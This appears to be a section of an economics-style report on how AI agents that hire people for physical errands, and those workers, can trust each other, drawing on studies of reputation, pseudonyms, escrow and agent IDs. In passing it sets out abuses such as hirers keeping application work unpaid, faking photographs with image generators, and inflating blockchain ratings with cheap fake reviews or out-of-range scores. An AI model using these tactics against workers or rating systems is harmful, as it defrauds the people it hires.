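The six classes add up to 35 listings, or 12% of the sample, but Mehta and Deshkumar report that the seven screening rules they tested caught 51 abusive listings, or 17%. Two listings belong to two classes each, so if anything 35 is too high and the gap is larger. They credit 34 correct catches to the rule for listings that offer many places at a low price. But five of the 35 listings were for only one worker each, so at most 30 could have matched that rule. Some of the listings counted as abusive in the test must therefore fall outside the six classes.

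The test's near-perfect result, with a single false alarm, should also be discounted somewhat, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the listings and then tested them on the same listings. They say this order prevents circularity. It does stop the rules from influencing the original labels, but it lets the labels influence the rules, which is the more common way to get a flattering result. They also added two borderline listings to the abuse total after the rules had flagged them.

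Much of the abuse in February 2026 seems to have been crude enough for simple rules to find. It is unclear how well the same rules would work on new listings. YeckehZaare also wrote keyword rules for a different purpose, to identify what proof a listing demanded, and they found only 10.4% of the listings that human readers judged to require proof of identity.

### Work taken at the application stage

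Escrow protects a worker only once the hirer has accepted them and paid the money in. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a way round it that they call "engage-then-ghost". The applicant does the work as part of applying, and the hirer keeps the result without accepting anyone. To test this, one of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. They followed the page and sent a screenshot. The page gained a follower, but the hirer never accepted the application or paid.

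That was a single application for a trivial job. The other evidence is that 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no filled places, which is possible because a hirer can close a listing at any time. A hirer who found somebody elsewhere or lost interest would also leave a listing with no filled places, so Mehta and Deshkumar go too far in concluding that hirers exploit the gap systematically.

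The gap is real, and it matters more for jobs where applicants can send the finished work with their application, such as taking a photograph, than for jobs like dog-walking. Suppose the $25 listing for a picture of the shopfront asks applicants to include the picture. If 20 people do, the agent has 20 pictures before it owes anyone money.

The manual that Pkg Stats reproduces describes a similar option for some jobs, in which a hirer can have people upload photos, videos or documents straight away instead of writing an ordinary application. An honest hirer has good reason to want this, because uploaded work is easier to compare than written applications. But people then do the work before they are accepted, and the manual uses the phrase "guaranteed payment" only for jobs offered to one named person.

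Mehta and Deshkumar propose that once people have applied for a job, the site should require the hirer to either pay for the work or formally reject it before closing the job. A formal rejection would still leave the photographer unpaid and the agent with the picture, but it would create a record that somebody could check for a pattern of rejections.

### What workers have to prove

An agent can't visit a shop to check that a worker's photograph of it is genuine, so it has to ask for evidence. YeckehZaare calls these demands a listing's "proof burden", which includes the evidence itself, repeated checks, and any action in the physical world that might expose the worker. Two people coded every listing for 13 such requirements, and a third settled their disagreements.

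Of the 779 listings, 48.5% required physical action, 37.1% asked for a photo, and 30.9% asked for proof of the individual worker's identity. Workers had to use or verify their own account on another service in 24.4% of listings, and 19.4% involved repeated checks. The price doesn't reflect these requirements, so a worker who sees "$25" may learn only from the small print that they also have to identify themselves.

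YeckehZaare also combined the requirements into a score from 0 to 5. The shop photograph shows how it works:

- A request for a photo alone starts at 2.
- Having to go somewhere to take it adds a point, which makes 3.
- If the agent also wants proof of location, the starting score rises to 4, because the worker now has to act in the physical world and prove where they were. Extra points for asking for two kinds of evidence and for combining evidence with physical action would bring the total to 6, but the scale stops at 5.

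A sensible precaution against old pictures from the web therefore raises a dull errand's score from the middle of the scale to the top. More than half of the listings (56.2%) scored 4 or 5, and those listings contained 154 different combinations of requirements. YeckehZaare chose the points without asking workers what bothered them, and recommends judging any single job by its list of requirements rather than its score. That seems right, since either a location stamp or a passport photo can bring a job's score to 5.

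If agents need more proof than people do, listings from agents should require more of it. The scores don't clearly show this, as 58.3% of listings with an agent or bot label scored 4 or 5, compared with 55.9% of those with a human label. A narrower comparison showed a larger difference, with 75.0% of agent-labelled listings including at least one of three requirements (physical action, proof of location or repeated checks), compared with 55.3% of human-labelled ones.

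YeckehZaare presents this as a hypothesis to test on new data, and there are good reasons to leave it there:

- YeckehZaare chose the three requirements after seeing the results, which makes a chance difference look more convincing than it is.
- The 72 agent-labelled listings came from only 20 display names, so they are closer to 20 independent observations than to 72.
- Proof of location was actually rarer in the agent-labelled listings, at 2.8% against 11.7%.
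- Research fieldwork made up 41.7% of the agent-labelled listings and 7.8% of the others. With fieldwork left out, the remaining difference could easily be chance.

The difference remained after YeckehZaare removed the names that appeared under both labels. But it may only reflect that the few people who labelled their accounts as agents in spring 2026 happened to want fieldwork done, in which case it would be weak evidence of what agents in general demand.

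### Listings that lead off the platform

Mehta and Deshkumar found that 18 of the 303 February listings on RentAHuman, about 6%, moved contact or payment off the site, usually to WhatsApp, Telegram or Snapchat. These listings are the closest thing in the data to informal hiring. The researchers counted all 18 as abuse, though a hirer might have an innocent reason to prefer an app that both sides already use.

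The effect on the worker is much the same whatever the reason. The site matches the two sides and then has no further role, and if payment also moves off the site, the worker loses the escrow. The listing may be the only public record of the job.

The 18 are only the hirers who announced the move in public. The count would miss hirers who swapped phone numbers with workers in private messages, and those who started in a messaging group and were never on the site.

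## How reputation makes a worker do the job without a contract

An agent that hires someone through a messaging group to photograph a shop has no escrow and no administrator to appeal to. If it sends the $25 first, it relies on the worker having a reason to walk to the shop instead of copying an old picture from the web. An employment contract gives an employee much of that reason.

An employment contract fixes the worker's duties, so opening the shop on time is an obligation rather than a favour. It sets pay that the worker can claim in court. It gives each side remedies when the other fails, usually a warning or dismissal in the employer's case. It also continues from day to day, so nobody has to renegotiate each morning and the worker has something to lose by behaving badly. Luna's staff in San Francisco had all of this, although Luna forgot its own disciplinary rules.

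Reputation can replace the employer's remedy. A worker with a record of past jobs risks losing future ones by cheating, even if this hirer never comes back, because other hirers can read the record. The record also provides a kind of continuity across many hirers. But reputation doesn't define the worker's duties. If the agent forgets to mention that the opening hours must be legible, a bad rating won't correct the omission. The worker's reputation also doesn't make the agent pay, which depends on whether the agent has a reputation of its own to protect.

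Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, cite Stewart Macaulay's earlier finding that firms very rarely relied on formal contracts or threatened to sue. Macaulay also had some evidence, which Klein and Leffler call sketchy, that firms mostly punished a broken promise by taking their business elsewhere.

### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler wanted to know when the threat of lost business is enough by itself, so their model has no courts to enforce promises, and its managers place no value on honesty. They concluded that a firm keeps its promises only if cheating would cost it more in future profit than it gains today. For a worker who does errands, a simple version of the condition is:

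*q* × *δs* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *g*

- *g* is the one-off gain from cheating.
- *s* is the surplus from each later job, meaning the pay minus what the effort is worth to the worker.
- *δ* (delta) is the weight the worker puts on the next job, between 0 and 1. It is lower when jobs are rare.
- *q* is the chance that somebody notices the cheating and attaches it to the worker's name.

The next job is worth *δs* today, the one after it *δ*²*s*, and so on, for a total of *δs*/(1 − *δ*).

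Suppose the photographer already has the $25, and the walk takes effort worth $15. An honest job leaves a surplus of $10, so *s* is 10. Cheating avoids the walk, so *g* is 15. If *δ* is 0.8, all the later jobs together are worth $40. With *q* at 0.5, the expected loss from cheating is half of that, or $20. This is more than the $15 gain, so the photographer does better by taking the walk. If *δ* is only 0.5, the later jobs are worth $10, the expected loss is $5, and the photographer does better by sending the old picture.

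We can think of *δ* as the chance that another job follows this one, so the worker can expect *δ*/(1 − *δ*) later jobs. The table gives the expected loss from cheating, which must be at least $15 for honesty to be worthwhile.

| Chance of another job (*δ*) | Later jobs expected | Loss if *q* = 0.2 | Loss if *q* = 0.5 | Loss if *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | $2 | $5 | $10 |
| 0.8 | 4 | $8 | $20 | $40 |
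| 0.9 | 9 | $18 | $45 | $90 |

This arithmetic assumes that every later job has the same pay and takes the same effort, that being caught once ends all future work, and that the worker can't start again under another name. It also assumes that nobody falsely accuses an honest worker and that the worker trusts future hirers to pay. Finally, it assumes that the worker cares only about money. That is too gloomy about most people, many of whom would take the picture simply because they had said they would, so the formula describes the minority that a hirer has to worry about.

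Cheating is much less profitable when the agent checks the picture before paying. If the agent has the same one-in-two chance of spotting a fake, a cheat collects the $25 only half the time, for an average of $12.50, against $10 for honest work. The extra gain from cheating falls from $15 to $2.50, and the prospect of one later job is enough to outweigh it. An agent therefore has good reason to pay late, as Luna did with its painters, provided workers will accept the risk of not being paid.

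Leaving part of the pay open may help too. *Discretionary Latitude and Relational Contracting* (2007) reports laboratory experiments on trade under contracts of varying completeness, including some that no third party could enforce. When a complete contract wasn't possible, leaving more terms open could make trade more efficient, because each side had more room to reward or punish the other. A photographer might work harder for $20 and a possible $10 tip than for a flat $25, but only if they believe the agent's promise of a tip.

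In an actual market, reputation can make workers do the job without a contract only if they keep the same names over time and have enough future jobs. Hirers must also be able to see the quality of the work and be willing to rate it truthfully.

### Names that last

Klein and Leffler assume in a footnote that a firm caught cheating "cannot begin business in this industry under a new name". Online, a worker can create a new name in a minute. Whether that ruins the deterrent depends on how much worse the worker does under the new name.

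The cleanest measurement of reputation's value comes from selling goods rather than labour. For *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues worked with John Swanson, a vintage postcard dealer with a net feedback score above 2,000. Swanson prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, picked at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names. Buyers at the time normally paid first and waited for the goods, as an agent does when it pays for a photograph in advance.

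Over 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to Swanson's established account than to the new accounts. The established account sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new ones. The 8.1% estimate is shaky because its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Some of the premium may also have come from old customers who remembered Swanson, since previous buyers accounted for 24% of the bidding on his established account and only 11% on the new ones.

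If the same discount applied to errands, an exposed cheat who started again would lose about $2 on each $25 job. With $2 in the formula instead of the $10 surplus, and *q* still at 0.5, the photographer would have to expect about 15 later jobs, rather than three, before honesty paid.

But a new worker may find it much harder to get started than a new seller of postcards. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested this on oDesk, an online market for remote work. Pallais randomly hired 952 of 3,767 applicants for a ten-hour data-entry job at $3 an hour or less, then publicly rated those who did any work. Among applicants with no previous oDesk job, only 12% of those not hired found any work there in the next two months, and the group's average earnings were $10. Of those hired and given an ordinary short review, 30% found further work, and average earnings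 were $27.

The ratings seem to have helped the hired workers get other work. While these workers were doing the data entry, other employers could see that they had a job but not how well they were doing it, and the workers were no more likely than the rest to get other work. Their chances improved in the week after the ratings appeared.

Hirers' reluctance to choose workers without a track record is unfortunate for honest beginners, but it also discourages workers with bad records from starting over under a new name. A worker who abandons a damaged account on a market like oDesk may go months without a job. In a messaging group where hirers take whoever answers first, a cheat can be back at work the same afternoon.

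#### Communities as a substitute for records

Groups of traders have sometimes relied on reputation without star ratings. The standard example is the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants studied in Greif (1993), *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*. They needed representatives in distant Mediterranean ports, who could easily have robbed them. Greif argued that the traders formed a coalition in which anyone who cheated one member could expect to lose profitable business with the others.

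Historians dispute how much the coalition did. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that none of the cases offered as evidence shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce their agreements. They accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates. Greif, in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, replies that courts and reputation generally both matter, but that the Maghribis relied on reputation while the Genoese of the following century relied more on law.

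If the traders could turn to courts, they are weak evidence that reputation can work alone, as it would have to for an agent dealing with an anonymous photographer. Even on Greif's reading, the traders shared a community in which news about people's identities and conduct spread, and a group of several thousand usernames is a poor substitute for that.

Theory supports this too. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, found two ways for people who keep changing partners to sustain cooperation. One works even if people know only their own experience. A single act of cheating sets off a contagion of uncooperative behaviour, and the fear of this keeps people honest (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, *Sustaining Cooperation*). That fear is unlikely to deter cheating on an errand, because a worker who sends one fake shopfront knows it won't end hiring in a large group.

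Kandori's other method is to give everyone a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and update it by fixed rules. These labels let a community achieve any outcome that benefits all its members. On a forum, an account with a long history could serve as the label, or a moderator could keep a list of members in good standing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that the threat of exclusion works well in small groups whose members can accurately see what the others do. So an agent looking for its photographer might do better in a neighbourhood group of 80 people than on a forum with 100,000.

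### Checking the work

A lasting name is no use if the hirer can't tell good work from bad. Pallais could tell, because data entry is easy to check against the original records. About 18% of the workers hired never returned the file or logged any hours. Of those who did return it, 30% got more than a third of the cells wrong. Not all of this was cheating, since many of the workers were beginners on very low pay, but a hirer who didn't check would have missed the errors.

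The agent can't check the photograph against a known answer, because it is paying to find out what the shop looks like. It can compare the photograph with older ones or ask for a particular detail, such as today's newspaper in the foreground. Image generators weaken these checks because they can add a newspaper too. In the photograph example with four later jobs in prospect, a worker does better by faking than by doing the job once *q*, the chance that the agent catches a fake, falls below 0.375. A fake that the agent catches one time in three is therefore worth sending.

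Fakes that are easy to make also let a cheat take on more jobs. In Klein and Leffler's model, hirers can secure honesty by paying more, as long as cheating doesn't let a firm expand its output enormously. At an interest rate of 5%, the extra output would have to exceed 20 times the firm's honest output for higher pay to fail. Klein and Leffler considered this condition easy to meet, and for a factory it is. But an honest photographer can visit only a few shops in an afternoon, while a person with an image generator could accept jobs in 50 towns. With *δ* at 0.8, someone who can sell five fakes in the time it takes to get one real picture gains by cheating at any fee, even if every fake eventually comes to light. Limiting how many jobs a new name can accept at once would do more to prevent this than raising the fee.

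The agent can also reject honest work by mistake. Suppose it rejects one honest picture in ten, and a rejection ruins the worker's name just as a detected fake would. Honest workers then expect fewer later jobs, so they gain less from honesty. With *q* at 0.5 and *δ* at 0.8, the expected loss from cheating falls from $20 to about $11.40, which is less than the $15 a worker gains by cheating. An agent that rejects anything doubtful may therefore get more fakes.

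Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk commonly complain of wrongful rejection. *Taking A HIT* (2016) describes how hirers can reject finished work without paying for it, while Amazon stays out of the dispute. The worker loses pay, time and some reputation, and has little recourse.

Some jobs are easy for any hirer to check. VICE profiled a 16-year-old in New York who found work through r/SlaveLabour, a Reddit forum, then with 135,000 subscribers, where people do small tasks for very small sums. Hirers paid him 50 cents a day per person to pester their friends and relatives with texts from an invented service called DAILY HIPPO FACTS, and he made more than $40 in his first week. A hirer could tell he was doing the job when the friend or relative complained. The work also repeated daily, so skipping one day's texts would have saved him little effort and might have lost him the rest of the week's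 pay.

That is one anecdote about a prank. Pallais hired people at random and followed them afterwards, but no one has run a similar experiment on forum hiring, so nobody knows how often workers on such boards take the money without doing the work.

### Enough work to come

The photographer must also expect future profits that cheating would put at risk. Klein and Leffler show that even if every customer hears about a fraud at once, a firm that only covers its costs has no reason to stay honest, because it has no future profit to lose. To keep it honest, customers have to keep paying more than the work costs. Klein and Leffler found the idea in Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workmen because people trusted them with precious metals.

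If the photographer expects only one later job and *q* is 0.5, the fee would have to rise from $25 to $45. The surplus would then be $30, and a 50% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $15, which equals the amount saved by cheating. The agent may have trouble justifying a $45 fee for a picture of a shop to its operator.

Competition between workers lowers pay, which leaves them with less to lose by cheating. Where applicants far outnumber jobs, as on RentAHuman, a worker has reason to offer to do the job for $16, barely more than the effort is worth. Even if that worker expected four later jobs, cheating would put only $2 at risk, so an agent that picks the cheapest offer hires someone with little financial reason to do the job.

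Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) saw similar undercutting in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, which simulated a market with language models as the workers. When the models could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut each other and spent less time on training. They also trained less for a flat fee than when pay depended on the quality of the work. People may behave differently, but the paper cites evidence that open bidding lowers pay in human online markets too.

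The small number of jobs is as much of a problem as the price. RentAHuman had so little work that most people who got a job there had no particular reason to expect another. A good record can improve their chances. Among all the workers Pallais studied, getting the experimental job raised average earnings on oDesk by about $20 after two months and $66 after six. These gains resulted from a single short job, but they overstate how much better off the workers were, since people had to work for the money.

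Most of that benefit had to come from other hirers, because more than half the firms on oDesk offered only one job. A hirer who won't return can't threaten to withhold the next job, so the threat has to come from a record that later hirers consult. That record is less complete if a worker's jobs are scattered across many names and channels.

Pallais also explains why the market doesn't produce enough of these records by itself. A hirer spends time when taking a chance on a beginner, but the benefit of a good rating goes mostly to the worker. The worker could pay for the chance by leaving a deposit, as StorJ's suppliers do, but the hirer would then have a reason to call the work bad and keep the deposit.

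### Truthful ratings

Records also have to distinguish good workers from bad ones, and on established platforms they have become worse at this. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where the share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. To test whether workers had simply improved, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comment, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become warmer, but far too little to explain the rise in scores, more than half of which was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

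The platform had also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor other employers would see. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four stars or more in public. After ten months the platform began to publish the private scores, combined in batches so that a worker couldn't tell who had given which. The scores started to rise immediately, although the written comments changed little. Employers had no reason to fear retaliation for a batched score, so it seems that many just didn't want to harm somebody's prospects. The higher scores that result make employers even more reluctant, because a four does real damage once nearly everyone has five stars.

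Inflation lowers *q* even if the agent checks the work perfectly, since it may notice a fake and still leave a decent score. Some information gets through, because anyone who knows the market now reads a four as a poor mark. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, are more optimistic about ratings generally. In their model, fitted to eBay data, 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy. An eBay shop can reach 25 sales in a week or two, but few people who run errands for agents have done 25 jobs, and a dishonest photographer will have changed names long before then.

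Detailed reviews help when there are only a few. Pallais gave some workers a comment that covered speed, accuracy and punctuality, and gave others only "It was a pleasure working with" followed by their name. Among workers rated four or five, revealing that they had missed a deadline cut their average earnings over the next two months by $35, while revealing that they had met it added $24. These are large effects for people who asked for $3 an hour or less. The comments on speed and accuracy made no visible difference, perhaps because readers had to click to see the end of the comment.

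Resnick and colleagues likewise suspect that most buyers in their second eBay experiment looked only at a seller's overall score and never opened the comments. They gave three of their new sellers one or two negative reviews and compared them with new sellers who had none, over 35 pairs of lots. Prices were no lower for the sellers with negative reviews, who sold 40% of their lots against 46% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Buyers had good reason to care about such reviews, because in earlier eBay data, sellers with short records and one previous neutral or negative review had trouble with 2.5% of later sales, against 0.7% for those with none.

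An agent can read every comment in seconds, which should make a bad review count for more. But the agent also has to act on what it reads, and the models that Andon Labs tested favoured hiring a shop worker despite warning signs in the application. Agents may also rate workers too generously. A manager as lenient as Luna may well give five stars to a worker who submits a blurred photograph.

A worker with years of praise can cheat now and then with little harm to their reputation. The platform that Filippas and colleagues studied therefore gave most prominence to the score for the last six months. Chiu and colleagues used a similar rule in their simulated market, reducing the weight of all earlier evidence each time a new result came in. In one set of runs they multiplied it by 0.85, so a result from ten jobs earlier counted for about a fifth as much as the latest. This stops workers from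 relying on old praise, but it also lets them recover quite quickly after being caught faking work, whereas the formula assumes that one exposure ends the worker's career.

Ratings can also be faked. eBay accepted a review only from someone who had completed a purchase, so for their second experiment Resnick and colleagues bought postcards from their own seller accounts and left those accounts bad reviews. A worker could get good reviews the same way for the price of a few small jobs, and a language model can now write the comments in as many different voices as needed. In a messaging group, anyone can vouch for anyone, so the worker could fake endorsements without paying for any jobs.

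## Whether a worker can rely on the agent's reputation

An agent can fake praise for itself as easily as a worker can. A photographer who sends the picture before being paid has to trust that the agent will pay the $25, that the message describes the job accurately, and that somebody will reply if the address is wrong.

The threat of lost business can keep an agent honest too, if it hires often under one name. But the agent gains more by cheating than the worker does. A photographer who sends a fake saves $15 of effort, while an agent that keeps the picture and doesn't pay saves the whole $25. If the agent can then post under a new name, it loses nothing by cheating.

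### The cost of free names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed communities whose members can drop a bad record whenever they like. Cheats escape punishment, and honest newcomers are also worse off because nobody can tell them apart from cheats who have just changed names.

Their model is a repeated game in which players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. Someone who cheats a cooperator gains 2, and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fraction *α* of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the history of every name.

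When players have permanent names, honesty is easy to sustain. They can follow a rule of cheating anyone who broke it in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else. When players can freely change names, the threat of punishment doesn't work, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. A threat to stop cooperating altogether, like Kandori's contagion, is too fragile, because one malicious member or one typing mistake ends cooperation across the whole community.

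What does work is making newcomers "pay their dues". A veteran sometimes cheats a newcomer, who cooperates anyway and puts up with it. If the probability of this is *p*, being a newcomer costs *p*(2 − *α*) more than being a veteran. A veteran who cheats gains 1 at once and has a 1 − *α* chance of still being around to pay the dues again, so in a large community with few mistakes *p* must be at least:

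1 / ((1 − *α*)(2 − *α*))

When a tenth of the players leave each round (*α* = 0.1), veterans have to cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet. The community loses *α*/(2 − *α*), or about 5%, of the benefits of full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does significantly better as long as new names are free.

The dues expected of newcomers are usually milder in practice. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader with no reputation mailed their card first. By that convention, an agent with a new name should send the $25 before the photographer leaves home, and an established agent can pay afterward. This works if the photographer has a track record, but if both sides are new, neither has much reason to go first.

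The proof also assumes that fewer than 30% of players leave each round, so most players stay long enough to recover their dues. An operator that needs only one photograph has no later rounds in which to recover them. Even an honest operator therefore has to accept poor terms for its only job or go through an intermediary.

### What counts as the same agent

A lasting name is informative only if whatever is behind it stays much the same, and the parts of an agent can change separately. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the model, the system built on it, and the instance, which is roughly one user's chat session. Two instances of the same system can behave differently if their users give them different instructions, an attacker hijacks one, or one malfunctions. An instance can also start further instances. What looked like one agent hiring ten photographers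 last month may have been ten sessions sharing an account.

| What changes | What stays | What the old record still tells a photographer |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Name, operator, instructions | Probably whether the operator pays, but less about how the agent judges pictures |
| The instructions | Name, operator, model | Little, if the agent now has orders to reject anything doubtful |
| The operator, after a sale of the account | Name and score | Almost nothing |
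| The name | Operator, model, instructions | A great deal, but the photographer can't find it |

The operator matters most for payment because the money belongs to the operator. The model matters more for whether the agent accepts the work. The seven models that Andon Labs tested responded differently to the same late employee. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, argues that an identity should bind together the operator, the software version, the wallet, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. A photographer could then see what had changed, but would still not know how much to discount the old ratings.

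Sales of accounts are not clearly bad for workers. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the prospect of selling a good name keeps its owner honest for as long as they hold it. But the buyer may want the name only to hire people for a few weeks without paying them, and workers who relied on the score would find out too late.

### When workers rated their employers

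The best evidence that a hirer's reputation can protect workers comes from Mechanical Turk. In *Turkopticon*, Irani and Silberman describe a browser add-on they built in response to employers there rejecting work without paying for it. Next to each job, it shows other workers' ratings of the employer's communication, generosity, fairness and promptness. By November 2013 it held 105,909 reviews of 23,031 employers.

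Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, tested whether such ratings affect recruitment. They opened 36 employer accounts on Mechanical Turk and gave 12 of them good reviews on Turkopticon, 12 bad reviews and 12 none. Each rated account received 8 to 12 reviews, with wording sampled from real ones. For 72 hours, the accounts then took hourly turns offering workers 20 cents to pick out the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt.

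Benson and colleagues report that well-rated accounts recruited about 50% faster than unrated ones and 100% faster than badly rated ones. Their table supports the second figure, but the first is closer to 37%. Over the full three days, the difference between well-rated and unrated accounts could be due to chance. It becomes statistically significant when they control for the day and hour and leave out the last 12 hours. The quality of the work did not differ noticeably between the groups.

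They left out those hours because a worker had posted a list of the 24 rated accounts on Reddit and suggested that the reviews were fake. Workers were watching for fake reviews, but these had already worked for more than two days, far longer than the afternoon an agent would need to get a dozen photographs.

In a second experiment, one research assistant picked jobs by the employer's rating and passed them to another, who did the work without knowing the rating. Employers with good ratings rejected 1.4% of the work, unrated employers 4.3%, and badly rated ones 7.5%. The well-rated employers paid an effective $2.83 an hour, and the other two groups just under $2. Good and bad employers both advertised about 28 cents a task, so workers could not tell them apart by the advertised price.

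Non-payment explained only about a fifth of the wage gap, and the rest came from tasks that took longer. For a photographer, an agent that never pays may likewise be a smaller risk than one that pays $25 but, after receiving the picture, also asks for the side entrance, the opening hours and a shot from across the road.

Benson and colleagues also studied seven Turkopticon outages, which lasted about ten hours on average. During the outages, well-rated employers whom few workers knew attracted less labour, well-known good employers attracted more, and badly rated employers were hardly affected. Ratings are therefore particularly useful to an honest agent that nobody has heard of.

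#### Why bad employers kept their names

Opening a new employer account took little more than filling in a form and waiting for approval, so Benson and colleagues were puzzled that badly rated employers didn't start again. One likely reason is that they could still recruit. When the researchers asked 100 workers how they chose employers, only 55 mentioned Turkopticon. Some employers may also have started again without anyone noticing. Unrated employers paid as badly per hour as badly rated ones, which could be because some had cheated workers under earlier accounts, or because inexperienced employers misjudged how long their tasks took.

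Amazon has since made renaming harder by requiring a unique tax identification number for each employer. A messaging group has no such rule, and no single list of employers to which workers could attach their ratings, as Turkopticon's users did with Amazon's accounts.

Ratings also depend on people who gain nothing by writing them. Praising a good employer attracts competitors for a limited number of jobs, yet thousands of workers did it. Silberman and Irani, in *Operating an employer reputation system*, list harassment and employers who reviewed themselves among the difficulties of running the site. Irani's later history, also titled *Turkopticon*, describes how the project moved from software to organising workers. A campaign needs a company to address its demands to. These workers had Amazon, but photographers hired by scattered agents would have no obvious equivalent.

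### Escrow, deposits and entry fees

Escrow protects the worker without requiring trust in the agent's reputation, but the worker pays for it. Execution Market, a service through which agents pay people for physical tasks, locks the payment before work starts and releases 87% of it to the worker, according to the project's own description in MCP Find's *Execution Market*. The worker would receive $21.75 for a $25 photograph.

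In the same description, the agent approves the evidence before the money is released. This kind of escrow shows that the $25 exists, but the photographer still needs a remedy if the agent rejects a good picture or stops answering. Automatic payment after a deadline, as on RentAHuman, protects the photographer if the agent stops answering. If the agent wrongly rejects a picture, somebody has to look at it, and paying a person for a few minutes can easily cost more than the fee.

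A deposit has the same weakness, since somebody has to decide when the agent forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick point out that a plain entry fee avoids this, because a cheat who changes names has to pay again and nobody has to judge whether it cheated. But the amount is hard to set. A $30 fee makes it unprofitable to take a name, cheat one photographer of $25 and disappear, but it doesn't deter an agent that hires 50 photographers the same afternoon and keeps the $1,250 it owes them. The fee also means that an honest operator who wants a single $25 picture pays $55 for it.

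Friedman and Resnick found that a fee large enough to deter rich cheats also keeps out poorer honest people. A deposit that rose with the number of unpaid jobs would be fairer to small hirers, but a deposit of $25 per open job is escrow.

### Identifiers that lead back to an operator

Another approach is to make names hard to replace. Ford and Strauss argue that accountability online usually fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each human can get exactly one online persona.

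Friedman and Resnick had suggested doing this with cryptography. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each community. It signs the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so even the intermediary doesn't know which pseudonym belongs to whom. In their model, everyone then cooperates except by mistake, and newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment at first.

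A limit of one pseudonym per person has to apply to the agent's operator, because software can copy itself and can't attend the in-person event where pseudonyms are issued. If an operator ran 50 agents, they would share one record, and an unpaid photographer's complaint about one would count against all of them. The photographer still couldn't sue, because the pseudonym hides the operator's legal name.

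Chan and colleagues' proposed ID goes further, combining an identifier for the instance with attributes such as the company running the system, past incidents, safety certificates, and links to any instance that created this one. They think IDs are most warranted when a system makes financial transactions or contacts real people, and the agent hiring a photographer does both.

The ID would be useful only if the photographer's app could detect when someone had altered an ID in transit, forged one in somebody else's name, or attached a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures can deal with much of this. The photographer must also trust whoever issued the ID, which is harder when an operator runs a model on its own computer and vouches for itself.

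*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds "identity binding", which means verifying a person or company and linking the agent to them. As with a car's number plate, strangers needn't see the owner's name if an authority can look it up. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because a leaked register would show who was behind every errand, including harmless ones people had reasons to keep quiet. Such a system is also least effective against the people it is most meant to catch. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that services still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how fast they can transact, so a hidden operator could keep hiring slowly.

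### Ratings on a blockchain

Some developers hope to do without a trusted issuer. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. It proposes separate registries for identities, feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. The first two went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

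*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
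| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as fake or coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded by the same source. This evidence is circumstantial, because one organisation might fund many honest reviewers. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks much more like automation than opinion. Even if this method is unreliable, the ratings still lack evidence, since 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never sent the kind of payment that the standard's users normally make.

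The original draft required the agent that did the work to authorise each client's feedback in advance. The version in use lets any account rate any agent except its own, and an owner can get round that exception by opening another wallet. Suppose an agent cheats its first photographer, who gives it 0 out of 100. The number of perfect scores *k* that will raise an average *m*, based on *n* ratings, to a target *t* is:

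*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up

With *n* = 1, *m* = 0 and *t* = 90, the agent needs nine fake ratings. At the median fees that Xiong and colleagues measured, those cost about 50 cents on Ethereum and two and a half cents on Base. One fake rating could also be enough, because the registry accepts scores far above 100. A rival could just as easily ruin an honest agent's rating with one very large negative score.

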